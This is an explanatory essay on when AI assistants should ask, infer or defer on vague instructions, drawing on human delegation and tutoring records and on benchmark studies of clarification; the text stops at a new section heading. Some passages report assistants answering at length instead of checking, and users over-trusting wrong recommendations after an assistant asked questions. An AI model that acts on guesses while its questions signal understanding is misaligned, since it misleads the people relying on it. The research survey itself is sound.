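# Human delegation, apprenticeship and tutoring records as standards for how AI assistants follow instructions

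## Asking, inferring and deferring, and the records that show people doing it

AI assistants carry out instructions that people write in ordinary language, and most of these instructions are incomplete. The writer leaves out what the reader presumably knows, along with much that the writer hasn't thought about. Human assistants, apprentices and teachers have always had to handle such gaps, and message logs, transcripts and supervisors' ratings record some of the ways they did it. Since the 1970s, researchers have used records like these to decide how a machine in a similar position should behave.

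People disagree about what records of human delegation, apprenticeship and tutoring can settle. Some want an AI to ask, and to decide for itself, about as often as a competent human assistant would. Others would use the records only to find out what an assistant had to learn before doing the job properly. One can also calculate how much asking is worth the trouble without using human behavior as a model, and some people think human assistants are the wrong standard.

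### One message, three ways to handle it

Suppose a manager writes to an assistant, "Book the usual place for Thursday's client dinner." The message doesn't give the restaurant's name, the time or the number of guests. It is an *underspecified request*, an instruction that leaves out information the assistant needs to do the task as intended. The manager is the *principal*, the person who gives the instruction and whose purpose the work serves. The *assistant* is the person or AI that carries it out.

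The assistant can *ask*, which means putting a question to the principal before or during the work, such as "Do you mean Carlo's, and for how many?" If the manager is on a plane until six, the restaurant may be full by the time the answer comes. Or the manager may answer at once, but with some irritation, because the assistant booked the last eight client dinners, all at Carlo's. Each question hands some of the work back to the manager, and answering five could take as much effort as phoning the restaurant.

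To *infer* is to settle an unstated point from context and act on it without asking. The calendar has eight dinners at Carlo's, always at half past seven, and Thursday's entry lists three guests from the client, so the assistant books a table there for four at the usual time. Most managers hope for this. But "the usual place" may have changed last month after a bad evening that the calendar doesn't mention, or one of the guests may be unable to eat anything on Carlo's menu. Nobody would then notice the error until all four had arrived.

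To *defer* is to leave a decision to the principal, or to follow the principal's choice where the assistant would have chosen otherwise. An assistant defers by holding tables at two restaurants and letting the manager pick, or by booking Carlo's because the manager said so, despite thinking it has gone downhill. If the assistant hands back every decision, the manager has delegated very little. An assistant who books Carlo's without mentioning the doubt may also leave the manager with a poor dinner that one sentence of warning would have prevented.

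Asking and deferring are easy to confuse because both are often phrased as questions. An assistant who says "Which restaurant do you mean?" is asking about a choice the manager has already made, while one who says "Would you like the private room?" is deferring to the manager on a choice nobody has made yet. An assistant can also defer silently by doing as told. People mix asking, inferring and deferring within one errand. For example, they infer the restaurant, ask how many guests are coming and let the manager decide whether to invite the client's boss. They also report what they inferred ("Booked Carlo's for four at 7:30, tell me if that's wrong"), which takes the manager a few seconds to read and leaves time to correct a mistake.

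Inferring can mean recognising what someone is asking for, or working out their plan and helping without being asked. Philip Cohen discussed an example that could be either in a paper in Joshi (1980), *Workshop on Interactive Man-Machine Discourse*. An expert helping a novice put together a toy water pump types that they need a clear bent tube for the bottom hole, and the novice replies that it's done. Taken literally, the expert had only stated a need. The novice might have recognised the remark as a request, or she might have worked out the expert's plan and helped it along on her own judgement. She does the same thing with the tube either way. Cohen made up the exchange, though he reported similar behaviour in experiments by telephone and teletype. In the dinner case, the two kinds of inference lead to different actions. Picking Carlo's is a reading of what the manager meant, while ordering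 taxis for the guests is help that the manager never asked for but may welcome.

### Common ground

"The usual place" is a good description between two people who have had eight dinners together, but it is useless to a temp on the first morning. The temp lacks *common ground* with the manager, which *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes as mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs and mutual assumptions. Knowledge is mutual only when both parties have it and know that they share it. The temp may have learned about Carlo's from the manager's expense claims, but if the manager doesn't know that, the manager shouldn't write "the usual place".

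People build common ground as they talk, and Clark and Brennan call the process grounding. A contribution to a conversation has two phases. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. In one recorded conversation they cite, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. On Clark and Brennan's account, he had not managed to ask her anything until they had cleared up what he said. A listener may fail to notice an utterance, notice it without hearing it properly, or hear it correctly without grasping what the speaker meant. An assistant that asks "Which place?" is in the third situation. Its question is a *clarification request*, a question about what the other person meant or wants.

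A clarification request is one kind of *grounding act*, an utterance that builds or checks common ground. Saying "okay" and reading back a phone number are also grounding acts. The term comes from a model that Traum, in *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems*, compares with an earlier one by Clark and Edward Schaefer. Clark and Brennan stress that people look for positive evidence that they have been understood and do not assume that silence means understanding. Often the evidence is a sensible next step. If the assistant replies "They only have 8:15 on Thursday", the manager can tell that the message was understood without either of them having to say so.

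How much evidence is enough depends on what the two people are doing. Clark and Brennan say that people try to reach the mutual belief that they have understood each other "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Brennan (1998), in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, gives an example close to the client dinner. Don emails Michael to propose lunch at a restaurant called Arizona. If Don hates waiting alone in public places, he'll want firm evidence that Michael is coming. If he plans to spend the afternoon at the bar there anyway, he needs less. The same message between the same two people can therefore require different amounts of checking, and someone who reads only the message can't tell how much.

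The theory also explains why managers write such messages. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, had pairs of people talk through a communication task, and argued that partners try to minimise their joint effort, meaning the work both do before they accept a description. A speaker who isn't sure how to describe something will often offer a rough version and let the partner fix it. One participant described an abstract figure as "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with a rising tone that invited correction. By this reasoning, a short instruction plus an occasional question can take the pair less work than a full specification every time. Clarification requests are then a normal part of how an instruction like "book the usual place" works, and its gaps are not a sign of carelessness.

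The effort of asking a question depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan point out that an "okay" is easy to time in speech but awkward when two people are typing to each other, and that changing speakers by email is a bit like starting a conversation from scratch, so people try to do more in each turn. A manager and an assistant who share an office may exchange ten small questions in an afternoon. If they work on different floors and have only email, they may exchange one long message instead, or the assistant may start guessing. This complicates using such behaviour as a *yardstick*, a measured feature of human records against which an AI's behaviour is scored, because the yardstick will partly measure the effect of the medium.

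### Who holds the goal, the skill and the authority

Here, a *record* means a transcript, message log or supervisor's rating of people working together. Four kinds come up often, and they differ in who wants the result, who knows how to get it and who may decide.

In workplace delegation, which includes exchanges between clients and freelancers, a principal passes a task to someone else. The subordinate may know far more about how to do the job but has no say over its purpose. Software designers have long been interested in such people. For *Administrative Assistants as Interruption Mediators*, Dabbish and Baker interviewed administrative assistants with a public reputation for excellence about how they decide whether to let someone interrupt the boss. They offered the answers as a source for automated systems that have to make the same decision. *Intelligent Assistants*, a more recent review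 by Dhiman, Wächter and colleagues (2022), begins with the history of assistance as human work before turning to software. Interviews are weaker evidence than logs because they record what assistants remember and approve of, which may differ from what they do.

An apprentice handles the equipment on a real job, supervised by an expert who has both the skill and the authority. Supervisors usually give a trainee more freedom in stages, so the same pair may behave quite differently a year later. Tutoring is similar, except that the exercise exists for the student's benefit, so a tutor who supplies the answer has failed even though the exercise is finished.

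In the simpler setting of a laboratory game, one player sees a target arrangement of figures or blocks, the other has the pieces, and the experimenter has decided what counts as success. Clark and Brennan trace a line of psychological research to such tasks. The players don't have years of shared history or careers at stake, so these games help isolate how people agree on what their words refer to, but they are poor evidence of how an assistant treats a boss.

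| Kind of record | Who holds the goal | Who holds the skill | Who holds the authority | Whose part the AI takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace delegation | The manager or client | Often the subordinate | The manager or client | Usually the subordinate's |
| Apprenticeship | The expert or employer, for the job; the apprentice also wants to learn | The expert | The expert | The expert's, in the early research; the apprentice's, if the AI is the one under supervision |
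| Tutoring | The student, who is there to learn, and often a school | The tutor | The tutor, over the lesson | Usually the tutor's |
| Laboratory game | The experimenter, who hands it to both players | Roughly equal; the instructing player has the information | The instructing player, within the rules | Either player's, depending on the design |

The last column shows where borrowing from records can go badly wrong. In delegation, the AI takes the subordinate's part and asks about things that the principal knows and it doesn't. In tutoring, it usually takes the teacher's part, and many of a teacher's questions are tests to which the teacher already knows the answer. Clark and Brennan mention a father who teaches his five-year-old son to play a game or work a machine, and who may go on checking long after the boy thinks he has understood. This is sensible when a father is teaching his child,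 but it would be very annoying from an assistant booking a dinner.

Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist then at the research institute SRI in California, similarly wrote in her introduction to a panel at the 1980 workshop where Cohen spoke that a computer system might act as an expert to an apprentice, a tutor to a student or a supplier of information. Users would expect different things from the system in each role, and it would need different information about them. She added that there was no taxonomy of such functions.

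### The compressor dialogues

Grosz had been working with human records for some years by then. In 1973 SRI, the former Stanford Research Institute, had begun a project for the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, to build a computer that could talk a human apprentice through the repair of electromechanical equipment. *Plan for a Computer-Based Consultant System* (Nilsson, Agin and colleagues, 1974) gave the reasons for the project. Human experts were scarce, and maintenance and training were expensive. Better manuals would not be enough, because a manual cannot respond to how the work is going or adjust its level of detail to the reader. Grosz, who still published under the name Deutsch, co-wrote the plan and led its language research.

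To find out what such a machine would have to do, the group recorded people doing it. The plan includes a long transcript of a taped session in which an expert guides an apprentice through reassembling a small air compressor. A screen kept the expert from seeing the apprentice or the compressor, so they could communicate only by speech. Comments beside the dialogue describe what the expert is doing at each point and what a computer would need to do the same. Nilsson and colleagues wrote that the dialogue defined their ultimate goal, "to be able to duplicate the performance of the human expert". They did not expect to reach that goal in five years, but they did expect to have a system that could take part in a conversation much like the one on the tape.

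The transcript shows many small decisions about whether to ask or infer. The apprentice asks where on the platform the motor goes, whether it matters which wire goes to which bolt, what a nut driver is, and whether to tighten a nut hard or just until it is snug. The expert often has to guess. At one point he assumes the wires are already in place and sends the apprentice to look for two nuts, but the apprentice stops him because the wires aren't in place. A comment beside this exchange says that vision would have prevented the error. Similar comments recur down the page, along with remarks that a laser pointer could have replaced a description. The screen made much of the talk on the tape necessary.

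In other sessions, which Grosz recalled in *Smart Enough to Talk With Us?* (2018), the expert ("who was eventually to be replaced by the system") and the apprentice sat in separate rooms and typed to each other over a teletype link, with a camera that could send still pictures on request. The researchers let the apprentice believe that the expert was a computer. To Grosz's knowledge, these were the first experiments of the kind now called Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden human plays the machine. In one fragment, the apprentice asks how to remove a flywheel, loosens two screws as instructed and then can't get the wheel off. The expert recommends a tool called a wheelpuller and asks whether the apprentice knows how to use it. The apprentice doesn't, so the expert explains. Both of them already knew the goal, and the expert asked the question to decide how much to say.

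In *Talking to a computer is not like talking to your best friend*, Jönsson and Dahlbäck count ten task dialogues and five database-query dialogues in Grosz's collection, gathered under varying conditions. Grosz did her main analysis on four of the task dialogues, and in two of those the users knew they were dealing with a person. She noticed that the language was more formal in the true simulations but found it hard to say exactly why. Jönsson and Dahlbäck thought this small sample understandable, given how much there was to analyse in each dialogue, but they regretted that so many later researchers reused Grosz's material when they could have collected their own.

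Nilsson and colleagues at SRI used the recorded dialogues to list what the system should be able to do, rather than to set how many questions it should ask. It should plan the assembly at several levels of detail, warn the apprentice about common mistakes, explain the purpose of a step, and accept advice from the apprentice. *The Representation and Use of Focus in Dialogue Understanding* (Grosz, 1977) examines how a computer could keep track of what two people have in mind as they move through a job. At the end of one successful session, the expert says "Plug it in" after half an hour in which nobody has mentioned the air compressor by name, and the apprentice knows what "it" is. The conversation follows the structure of the task, so a system with a model of the task can work out the reference without asking.

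SRI's computer was meant to give step-by-step instructions for a human to carry out, which is nearly the reverse of the client dinner. The two parts of the definition of a principal apply to different people here, because the expert gives the instructions while the purpose belongs to whoever needs a working compressor. These dialogues are a good source on how a knowledgeable party should handle someone who is struggling with a wrench, but a much poorer one on when a subordinate should go back to the boss.

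### Four things to measure

A record of people working together can yield at least four measurements: how often they ask, when they ask, what they ask about and how the work turned out. These need different evidence and can support different conclusions, so treating them as one quality, such as helpfulness, would be a mistake.

The frequency of questions is the easiest thing to count and probably the easiest to misread. An assistant who asks three questions in a week may have received three unclear instructions or thirty. A count needs a denominator, ideally the number of points the instructions left open, and somebody has to decide what those were. The rate of checking also depends on its purpose. Clark and Brennan report that customers in British calls to directory enquiries repeated the operator's number back more than 70 percent of the time, but in those calls one wrong digit makes the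 number useless. A more serious problem is that inferences, unlike questions, usually leave no trace in the transcript. If the assistant books Carlo's and it was the right place, the log contains one instruction and one confirmation, whether the assistant weighed three alternatives or never thought about it.

Timing takes more interpretation. Deutsch's paper in Diller (1975), *Proceedings 13th Annual Meeting Association for Computational Linguistics*, analyzes a compressor session almost line by line. The expert suggests attaching the pump to the platform, and the apprentice says "O.K." Deutsch notes that this could mean the job is finished, but it comes straight after the instruction and the job takes a while, so it must mean the apprentice has understood. The expert lets a suitable time pass and then asks what the apprentice is doing. The pause before the question is part of the skill,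 and a simple count of questions would miss it. In *Cues and control in Expert-Client Dialogues*, Whittaker and Stenton studied how control of the conversation shifted in four dialogues. They found that people used regular signals when things were going well and interrupted when they were not. A question in mid-task may therefore be a sign of trouble that began earlier. For the dinner, asking about the number of guests causes little disruption on Monday but is almost pointless by Thursday at seven.

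The content of questions is perhaps most directly useful to a designer. The compressor apprentice asked about the identity and position of parts, the method and how much force to use, and also whether to put the nut driver back afterwards, which is closer to asking for permission. A designer can use such questions to build an *answer key*, which lists what the assistant in a record needed to find out. The key for the dinner would list the restaurant, the hour, the number of guests and maybe their diets. An AI with access to the calendar could find out most of these without asking the manager, just as a camera would have made some of the SRI expert's questions unnecessary.

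Whoever draws up the key is an *overhearer*, someone who reads or hears a conversation without taking part in it. This is not always a handicap. Grosz observed that readers of her transcripts had no trouble with "Plug it in" either, but they had half an hour of talk about a single machine in front of them. "The usual place" refers to eight earlier dinners that are not described in the message, so an outsider could easily mark a question about it as necessary when it was not, or unnecessary when it was.

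The outcome is the hardest to get, at least outside a workshop. At SRI the test was to switch the compressor on, but a client dinner has no equally clear test. The assistant can make the correct booking and still annoy the manager by sending four messages about it, or guess wrong about Carlo's and the clients may still enjoy the dinner. A supervisor's rating may capture some of this, but it also reflects how much the supervisor likes the assistant. A cleaner method is to have people do the same task as the AI under the same rules and score both, which gives a *human baseline*. Even then, the score applies only to one particular mixture of asking and guessing. If a session ended with a running compressor after twenty questions, nobody can tell from that session alone whether ten would have been enough.

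## The case for matching human assistants

A manager who wants a table booked can write just "the usual place" because a human assistant will ask if the instruction is unclear. On Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's account, this saves the pair effort overall. If a new assistant never asks and the manager keeps writing the same way, the assistant will make bookings without the details that a question used to settle.

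This is probably the best reason to want an AI to check its understanding about as often as a competent person would. It holds even if human assistants have mediocre habits, because those are still the habits the writer was counting on. An assistant that checks less than a person will misread instructions, while one that checks more makes the writer spend the effort that the short message was meant to save. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) restates the point that grounding depends on evidence of understanding, and an assistant that acts on its first reading gives that evidence only once the work is done.

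The argument depends on people writing to machines much as they write to each other. If so, AI assistants that check their understanding less than people do should leave users with more misunderstandings to correct, and better checking should help assistants understand what users want. Researchers have tested each of these claims, with mixed results.

### The same conversation with a different speaker

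*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared people with large language models, using three collections of written conversations in which one person plays an expert. In the first, teachers give one-to-one English lessons in a chatroom. In the second, crowdworkers with some training support people in distress, and in the third, one person tries to persuade another to give to charity. The researchers sampled 100 conversations from each collection and cut them to the typical length, 92 messages for the lessons and about 20 for the others.

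At each of the expert's turns, the researchers gave a model the conversation so far and a short instruction, such as to role-play a therapist, and had it write the next message. They then put the expert's real message back and moved on to the next turn. Each of the expert's messages can therefore be compared with one the model wrote from the same history, which makes the comparison unusually fair. However, the model never receives an answer to its own questions, so the method can't show whether those questions would have been useful.

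The researchers counted three grounding acts: clarification requests, follow-up questions and messages that only acknowledge what was said. A follow-up asks for more about something already understood. They mention Benotti and Blackburn's test for telling the two kinds of question apart, which is to put "O.K." in front. "O.K., do you mean Carlo's?" sounds odd, so it is a clarification request, while "O.K., who's coming?" sounds natural, so it is a follow-up. GPT-4 did the labelling, after the researchers had checked its labels against their own.

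Their first measure was the base rate, the percentage of messages that contain a given act. Their second was *Cohen's kappa*, which measures whether two parties do the same thing in the same places, after allowing for luck. Luck matters a great deal here, because two speakers who rarely ask questions will agree on most turns simply by both not asking. The formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of turns on which the two agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each performs the act. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and a negative value is worse than chance.

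The table gives the base rate for the human experts, then for GPT-3.5, with kappa in brackets.

| Conversations | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarification requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| English lessons | 12.0% / 11.6% (0.17) | 16.6% / 5.7% (0.18) | 3.8% / 0.6% (0.00) |
| Emotional support | 27.9% / 10.8% (0.12) | 12.9% / 1.1% (0.03) | 3.1% / 0% (0.00) |
| Persuasion | 8.2% / 1.7% (0.03) | 6.1% / 1.8% (0.26) | 0.3% / 0% (0.00) |

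On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than the humans' to contain a grounding act. In the lessons, however, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions almost exactly as often as the teachers, but usually in different places (kappa 0.17). In 1,000 messages, the teachers would ask about 120 follow-ups, and these figures imply that the model would ask one in the same place roughly 31 times, compared with 14 by chance. Some disagreement is normal, since two human therapists who continued the same support conversations reached a kappa of only about 0.36 on follow-ups, but that is still well above the model's.

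Shaikh and colleagues then looked for the cause. After a language model learns to predict text, developers usually train it on example answers and then on preferences, which are pairs of answers with a judgement about which is better. The researchers put an open model, Mistral 7B, through both stages and repeated the emotional support test at ten points in each. Training on example answers made no clear difference, but preference training steadily reduced the model's agreement with the human supporters on all three acts.

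Its effect on the number of grounding acts was less uniform. By the end, Mistral's follow-up questions had dropped from 20% of messages to 16%, but its acknowledgements had risen from 12% to 19%. In a separate group of Llama models trained on real human feedback, grounding acts fell by 7 to 12%, depending on the training method, and agreement with people fell by about 40%. A possible reason is that the preference data favored answers without questions. In UltraFeedback, the dataset used for Mistral, 18.4% of the rejected answers contained a question, compared with 13.8% of the preferred ones. A judge who compares single replies has little reason to reward a question, because the benefit comes in a later reply that the judge never sees.

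A model told to ask more can evidently reach or pass the human rate while still asking in the wrong places. When the researchers instructed GPT-3.5 to clarify, follow up and acknowledge "like a trained therapist", and warned it not to overdo this, follow-ups rose from 11% of its messages to 42%, compared with 28% for the humans. But its agreement with the humans on where to follow up rose only to a kappa of 0.26, and the few clarification requests it now made matched theirs slightly less well than chance.

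These results are from 2023, and the models tested have long been superseded. The human experts were teaching, comforting or persuading, not carrying out assigned tasks. The study shows that models of the time talked less carefully than people did, but it offers little direct evidence about assistants given a task such as booking a table.

### Users who do the checking themselves

If an assistant doesn't check, its user has to. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) looked for this in 55,344 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people agreed to share in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models, and 13,100 from Microsoft's Bing Chat. For comparison, they used 490 dialogues from MultiWOZ, a dataset in which a person plays the assistant.

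Users of the AI systems repaired a misunderstanding, as in "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python", in 18% of their turns, compared with 3% for users with a human assistant. They reworded a request in another 5% of turns, compared with 4%. On WildChat, about one session in ten repeated or corrected an instruction from a session within the previous half hour, which suggests that the user had given up and started again. Corrections also tended to follow one another. A WildChat user's first message had a 12% chance of being a correction of this kind, but a message that came right after such a correction had a 30% chance of being another. On Bing Chat the figures were 8% and 32%.

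So far this is what the argument for matching predicts, but the study's best-known figures are easy to misread. According to the abstract, language models were three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification and sixteen times less likely to make follow-up requests. The humans in this comparison were the users the models were serving, who clarified in 6% of their turns, while the models did so in 2%. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in 2% of their turns, so measured against human assistants, the models did not ask for clarification too rarely.

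Yet the people served by human assistants needed far fewer repairs. Follow-up questions may be one reason, since users and assistants asked them in much more similar numbers in MultiWOZ. Length may be another. The models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants, and they may have been giving long answers that covered several readings of a request instead of asking which one the user meant. The human assistants' tasks may also have been easier. Shaikh and colleagues warn that differences between the datasets make direct comparison difficult.

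The researchers also built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. To decide which messages needed a question, they trained a model to predict, from the opening message alone, how the user would continue. If it predicted a correction or a request for clarification, the right response was to clarify. If it predicted a follow-up, the right response was to ask a follow-up question, and if it predicted none of these, the assistant should just answer. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, below the 33% the researchers give for random choice. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and about 2% otherwise, because they answered nearly everything straight away. Adding an instruction to ask whenever the predictor predicted a problem raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to 54%.

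RIFTS shows clearly that these models hardly ever asked for clarification, but it is weaker evidence that a person would have. The predictor was only modestly better than chance, although the researchers kept only its most confident correct predictions. It had also learned from what users did after an AI answered them. RIFTS counts "What causes tailbone pain?" as a message that needs clarification, but many sensible people would begin by listing the common causes.

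### Later models ask more

By 2025, it was already becoming less true that AI assistants never ask questions. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 500 simulated requests that each lacked crucial information. Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored the first reply out of ten, deducting four points, for example, if the reply's questions missed the most important unknown.

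The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 0.4%, and twelve of the older models scored under 10%. Models released in July and August 2025 did far better, with Claude Opus 4.1 at 62.2%, Grok 4 at 78.3%, and GPT-5 with reasoning at 81.4%. The rise was uneven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 1.1% to 66.9% between its June and October 2024 versions, while o3 scored 4.3% only four months before GPT-5 came out. These jumps look more like the result of training choices than of general improvement. Almost any addition to the request, such as a word limit, also lowered the October Sonnet's score.

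Sturgeon and colleagues had people help grade some of the replies, but they did not have people answer the requests. A score of 81% could therefore be close to what a good human assistant would get, or it could come from asking far more questions than a person would. They acknowledge that experienced users may know their request is ambiguous and prefer a good guess to a delay.

Models also differ from each other as much as they have changed over time. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models underspecified office tasks and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash never did. With this much variation between models, whether people get more out of their questions is a more useful comparison than whether they ask more often than AI in general.

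### Finding the right product out of fifteen

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison by separating finding out what a user wants from doing it. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical model of choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the user's real task and how clearly the user currently has it in mind. The assistant sees only the conversation, and at each turn it can either say something to the user or declare that it is ready to start work.

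In the shopping version, the assistant must identify one target product, which the researchers mix with 14 similar items from Amazon. Another language model plays the shopper and opens with a request at one of three levels of detail. For a toy excavator, the vaguest is "I need something to keep him busy", while the most concrete mentions a little kid who loves big construction vehicles and gets bored with quiet toys. During the conversation, a further model updates the shopper's idea of what they want, moving it towards the target only as far as the assistant's questions justify. After each turn, the assistant ranks the 15 products in a separate thread. The main score is how often it ranks the target first when it commits to a choice. Random guessing would score 6.7%.

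The researchers told all 14 models to keep asking short questions, one per turn, until they were confident, so a lack of instruction to ask can't explain low scores. With the vaguest opening lines, the models averaged 22% on shopping, 28% on professional assignments and 32% on computing tasks. GPT-5.4 typically stopped asking after one or two turns, while the Claude and Gemini models took about four to six and the small Qwen3.5-9B six to nine.

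General competence explained only part of the difference in how well the models found the target. A model's ability to do the work accounted for 43% of the variation between models on professional assignments and 50% on computing tasks. It could explain very little on shopping, because all 14 models scored between 81% and 88% with complete requests. When they had to discover the request, their average ranking of the target varied from 0.28 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that better performance on fully specified tasks may help but won't be enough to produce an assistant that finds out what people mean.

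For the human baseline, 50 crowdworkers played the assistant. Each talked with the simulated shopper about one of five products for up to 15 turns, starting from a concrete opening line, and then ranked the candidates. They ranked the right product first 48.0% of the time. On the same products, the best model, GLM-5.1, did so 36.9% of the time, and the median model about 25%.

| Product | People | Best model |
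|---|---|---|
| Antacid | 66.7% | 38.5% |
| Wellington boots | 50.0% | 23.1% |
| Travel mug | 18.2% | 7.7% |
| Dog treats | 66.7% | 100% (several models) |
| Toiletry bag | 33.3% | 69.2% |

People beat every model on three of the products. But 13 of the 14 models beat people on the dog treats, and that one item accounts for nearly all of some models' scores. GPT-5.4 found the dog treats every time and the toiletry bag once in 13 attempts, but it never found the other three products.

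### Swapping the transcripts

A person might do better than a model at this task by getting more useful information from the shopper or by drawing better conclusions from the same information. Dai and colleagues separated these two explanations by having the models pick the product from the human assistants' transcripts. The median model's score rose from about 25% with its own conversations to 49.5% with the humans' conversations, and eight models did better than the people who had held those conversations.

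In this test the models drew their own conclusions, but from the human conversations instead of their own. Their scores rose to the human level or above, so the human conversations contained information the models needed and had largely failed to get in their own. This is good evidence that the human advantage was in questioning, because better transcripts would have helped little if the models had been weak at inference.

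The result doesn't show which part of questioning made the difference. People may have asked about better things, asked more questions before stopping, or phrased them so that the shopper revealed more, and the transcripts don't separate these. The swap also went in only one direction. The evidence would be stronger if people had guessed from the models' transcripts and done just as badly as the models. For the matching position, the result supports learning to ask questions as effectively as people do, but gives no particular support to asking as often.

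Training can close some of the gap. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when it ranked the hidden product highly. On vague requests its score rose from 15.2% to 23.6%, and the share of cases where it was confident but wrong fell from 53% to 19%. On the five products from the human study it scored 27.5%, still far below the people. The training did not use human conversations as examples to imitate, and it rewarded only the result of the model's questions, so the model could ask them in any way.

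### How much weight 50 shoppers can bear

The human score is based on 24 successes out of 50, a small sample for setting a standard. Its standard error is 7.1 percentage points, and that of the best model, GLM-5.1, is 6.0, so the humans' 11-point lead over GLM-5.1 could easily be due to chance. Their lead over the median model is less likely to be. The error margins for single products also imply that only six people handled the toiletry bag and nine the dog treats.

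A second score from the same experiment puts the people last. It gives credit for ranking the target near the top even if it isn't first, and takes off a little for each turn used:

reward = 1.5 × (1 − (rank − 1)/14) − 0.02 × turns

People averaged 0.64 on this, below all 14 models, which ranged from 0.70 to 1.10. Long conversations can't be the whole explanation, because even 15 turns lower the score by only 0.30. People must have put the right product first more often but ranked it far down when they missed. Perhaps they chose a favourite and took little care over the order of the rest. A customer who wants one product delivered would care mostly about the first place, so the 48% figure is the more natural measure. However, the human lead depends on choosing that measure.

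The test was also bound to reward questioning, because the simulated shopper was instructed to give brief answers, volunteer nothing and let the assistant ask. A real customer might mention the important thing unprompted. Dai and colleagues checked the simulator by having real people play the shopper for three of the models, with products they had bought. The models identified 40.9% of the products with real shoppers and 42.0% with simulated ones, which is reassuring. However, the real shoppers already knew exactly what they wanted, so the check doesn't cover people with only a vague need. GPT-5.4 also scored 50.0% with real shoppers and 36.5% with simulated ones. Both figures have wide margins of error, but the difference is about as large as the one between the crowdworkers and the best model.

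Shopping was also the setting where a concrete opening line helped the models least, raising their average from 22% to 28%. The same change raised it from 28% to 88% on professional assignments and from 32% to 78% on computing tasks. No one tested people on those two kinds of task, where the concrete opening would have left them much less room to outscore the models.

Finally, the researchers ran every model with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Reasoning lets a model work through a problem before it replies, which could plausibly help it decide what to ask next. The models are also no longer the newest. The experiment shows that some people questioned a simulated shopper better than GPT-5.4 and its contemporaries did with little or no reasoning. A fair comparison would need current models with reasoning on.

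### What newer models do with their questions

More recent tests don't repeat the transcript swap, but they show how current models ask questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities, some of whom leave requirements unsaid. On tasks that involve finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model went above 5%. Of 609 questions from all the models, only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said and the rest weren't about any requirement. The transcript swap pointed to the same weakness.

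The agents adjusted to how much say the user wanted. When users asked to review an action first, the agents asked them a question 78% of the time, mostly for confirmation, compared with 16% when users told them to go ahead. A good human assistant would presumably do something similar.

Many models still struggle to recognise when they need to ask for clarification. *NFTBench* (2026) sets tasks involving NFTs, digital tokens that record ownership, and an agent can't complete some of them properly without asking. Ten of 15 models solved at most 30% of the constructed tasks that required clarification, though twelve solved over 70% of the constructed tasks that were feasible without it. The best models have largely overcome this problem. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 11 of the 13 clarification tasks in the whole set, while DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, which completed as many tasks overall, succeeded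 on six.

In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), two people judged whether 100 vague requests called for a question before trying to answer. They said yes for at least 96% of the partly vague requests and all of the fully vague ones. Without special prompting, Qwen3.5-27B asked a question in about 2% of cases. The difference is partly artificial, because the judges saw the complete request next to the vague one, and people who can see what is missing tend to think it worth asking about. A working assistant first has to notice that something is missing, and may be able to make a good guess.

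One result suggests that people's advantage over models may not lie in asking questions. *FinInteract* (2026) had people and models answer ambiguous financial questions after a chance to ask for clarification. On a sample of 50, the people resolved only 30%, which was still better than any of the five models. Yet they asked about the right category of ambiguity 72% of the time, while the weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, did so 94% of the time. The measure favors models that mention several categories at once, whereas the people asked one focused question, so the people may still have been the better questioners. But the result shows that an assistant can raise the right topic and then fail to use the answer.

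That possibility is a problem for the matching argument, because people take a question as a sign that they have been understood. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people make everyday decisions with an AI assistant that either did or didn't ask clarifying questions. Some of its recommendations broke a condition the person had explicitly set. People whose assistant asked questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they spent less time checking its answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were more likely to let a mistake through if it concerned something the assistant had asked about. A manager who has just answered a question about a guest's allergy may be less inclined to check that the restaurant can cater for it.

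## The case for using records to find out what had to be asked

Suppose the assistant booking the client dinner asked about diets, and the manager replied that one guest had a nut allergy. A later reader of the exchange learns that this assistant asked before booking, which may have been good judgement or just habit. The reader also learns that the restaurant had to be able to feed someone with a nut allergy, which would have been true whoever asked.

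A record can serve as an answer key that includes a fact the assistant had to find out, such as an allergy, but not the question that uncovered it. This works even if the human assistant is a poor example to follow, because the record only has to show what the principal wanted but hadn't said. The AI can then find that out by asking, searching the files or inferring it. This avoids some of the trouble with matching, since it doesn't matter that the assistant was shy or had only email. It also fits Dai and colleagues' transcript swap, in which models did well once they had the information that people had got from the shopper.

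### Turning freelance jobs into a test

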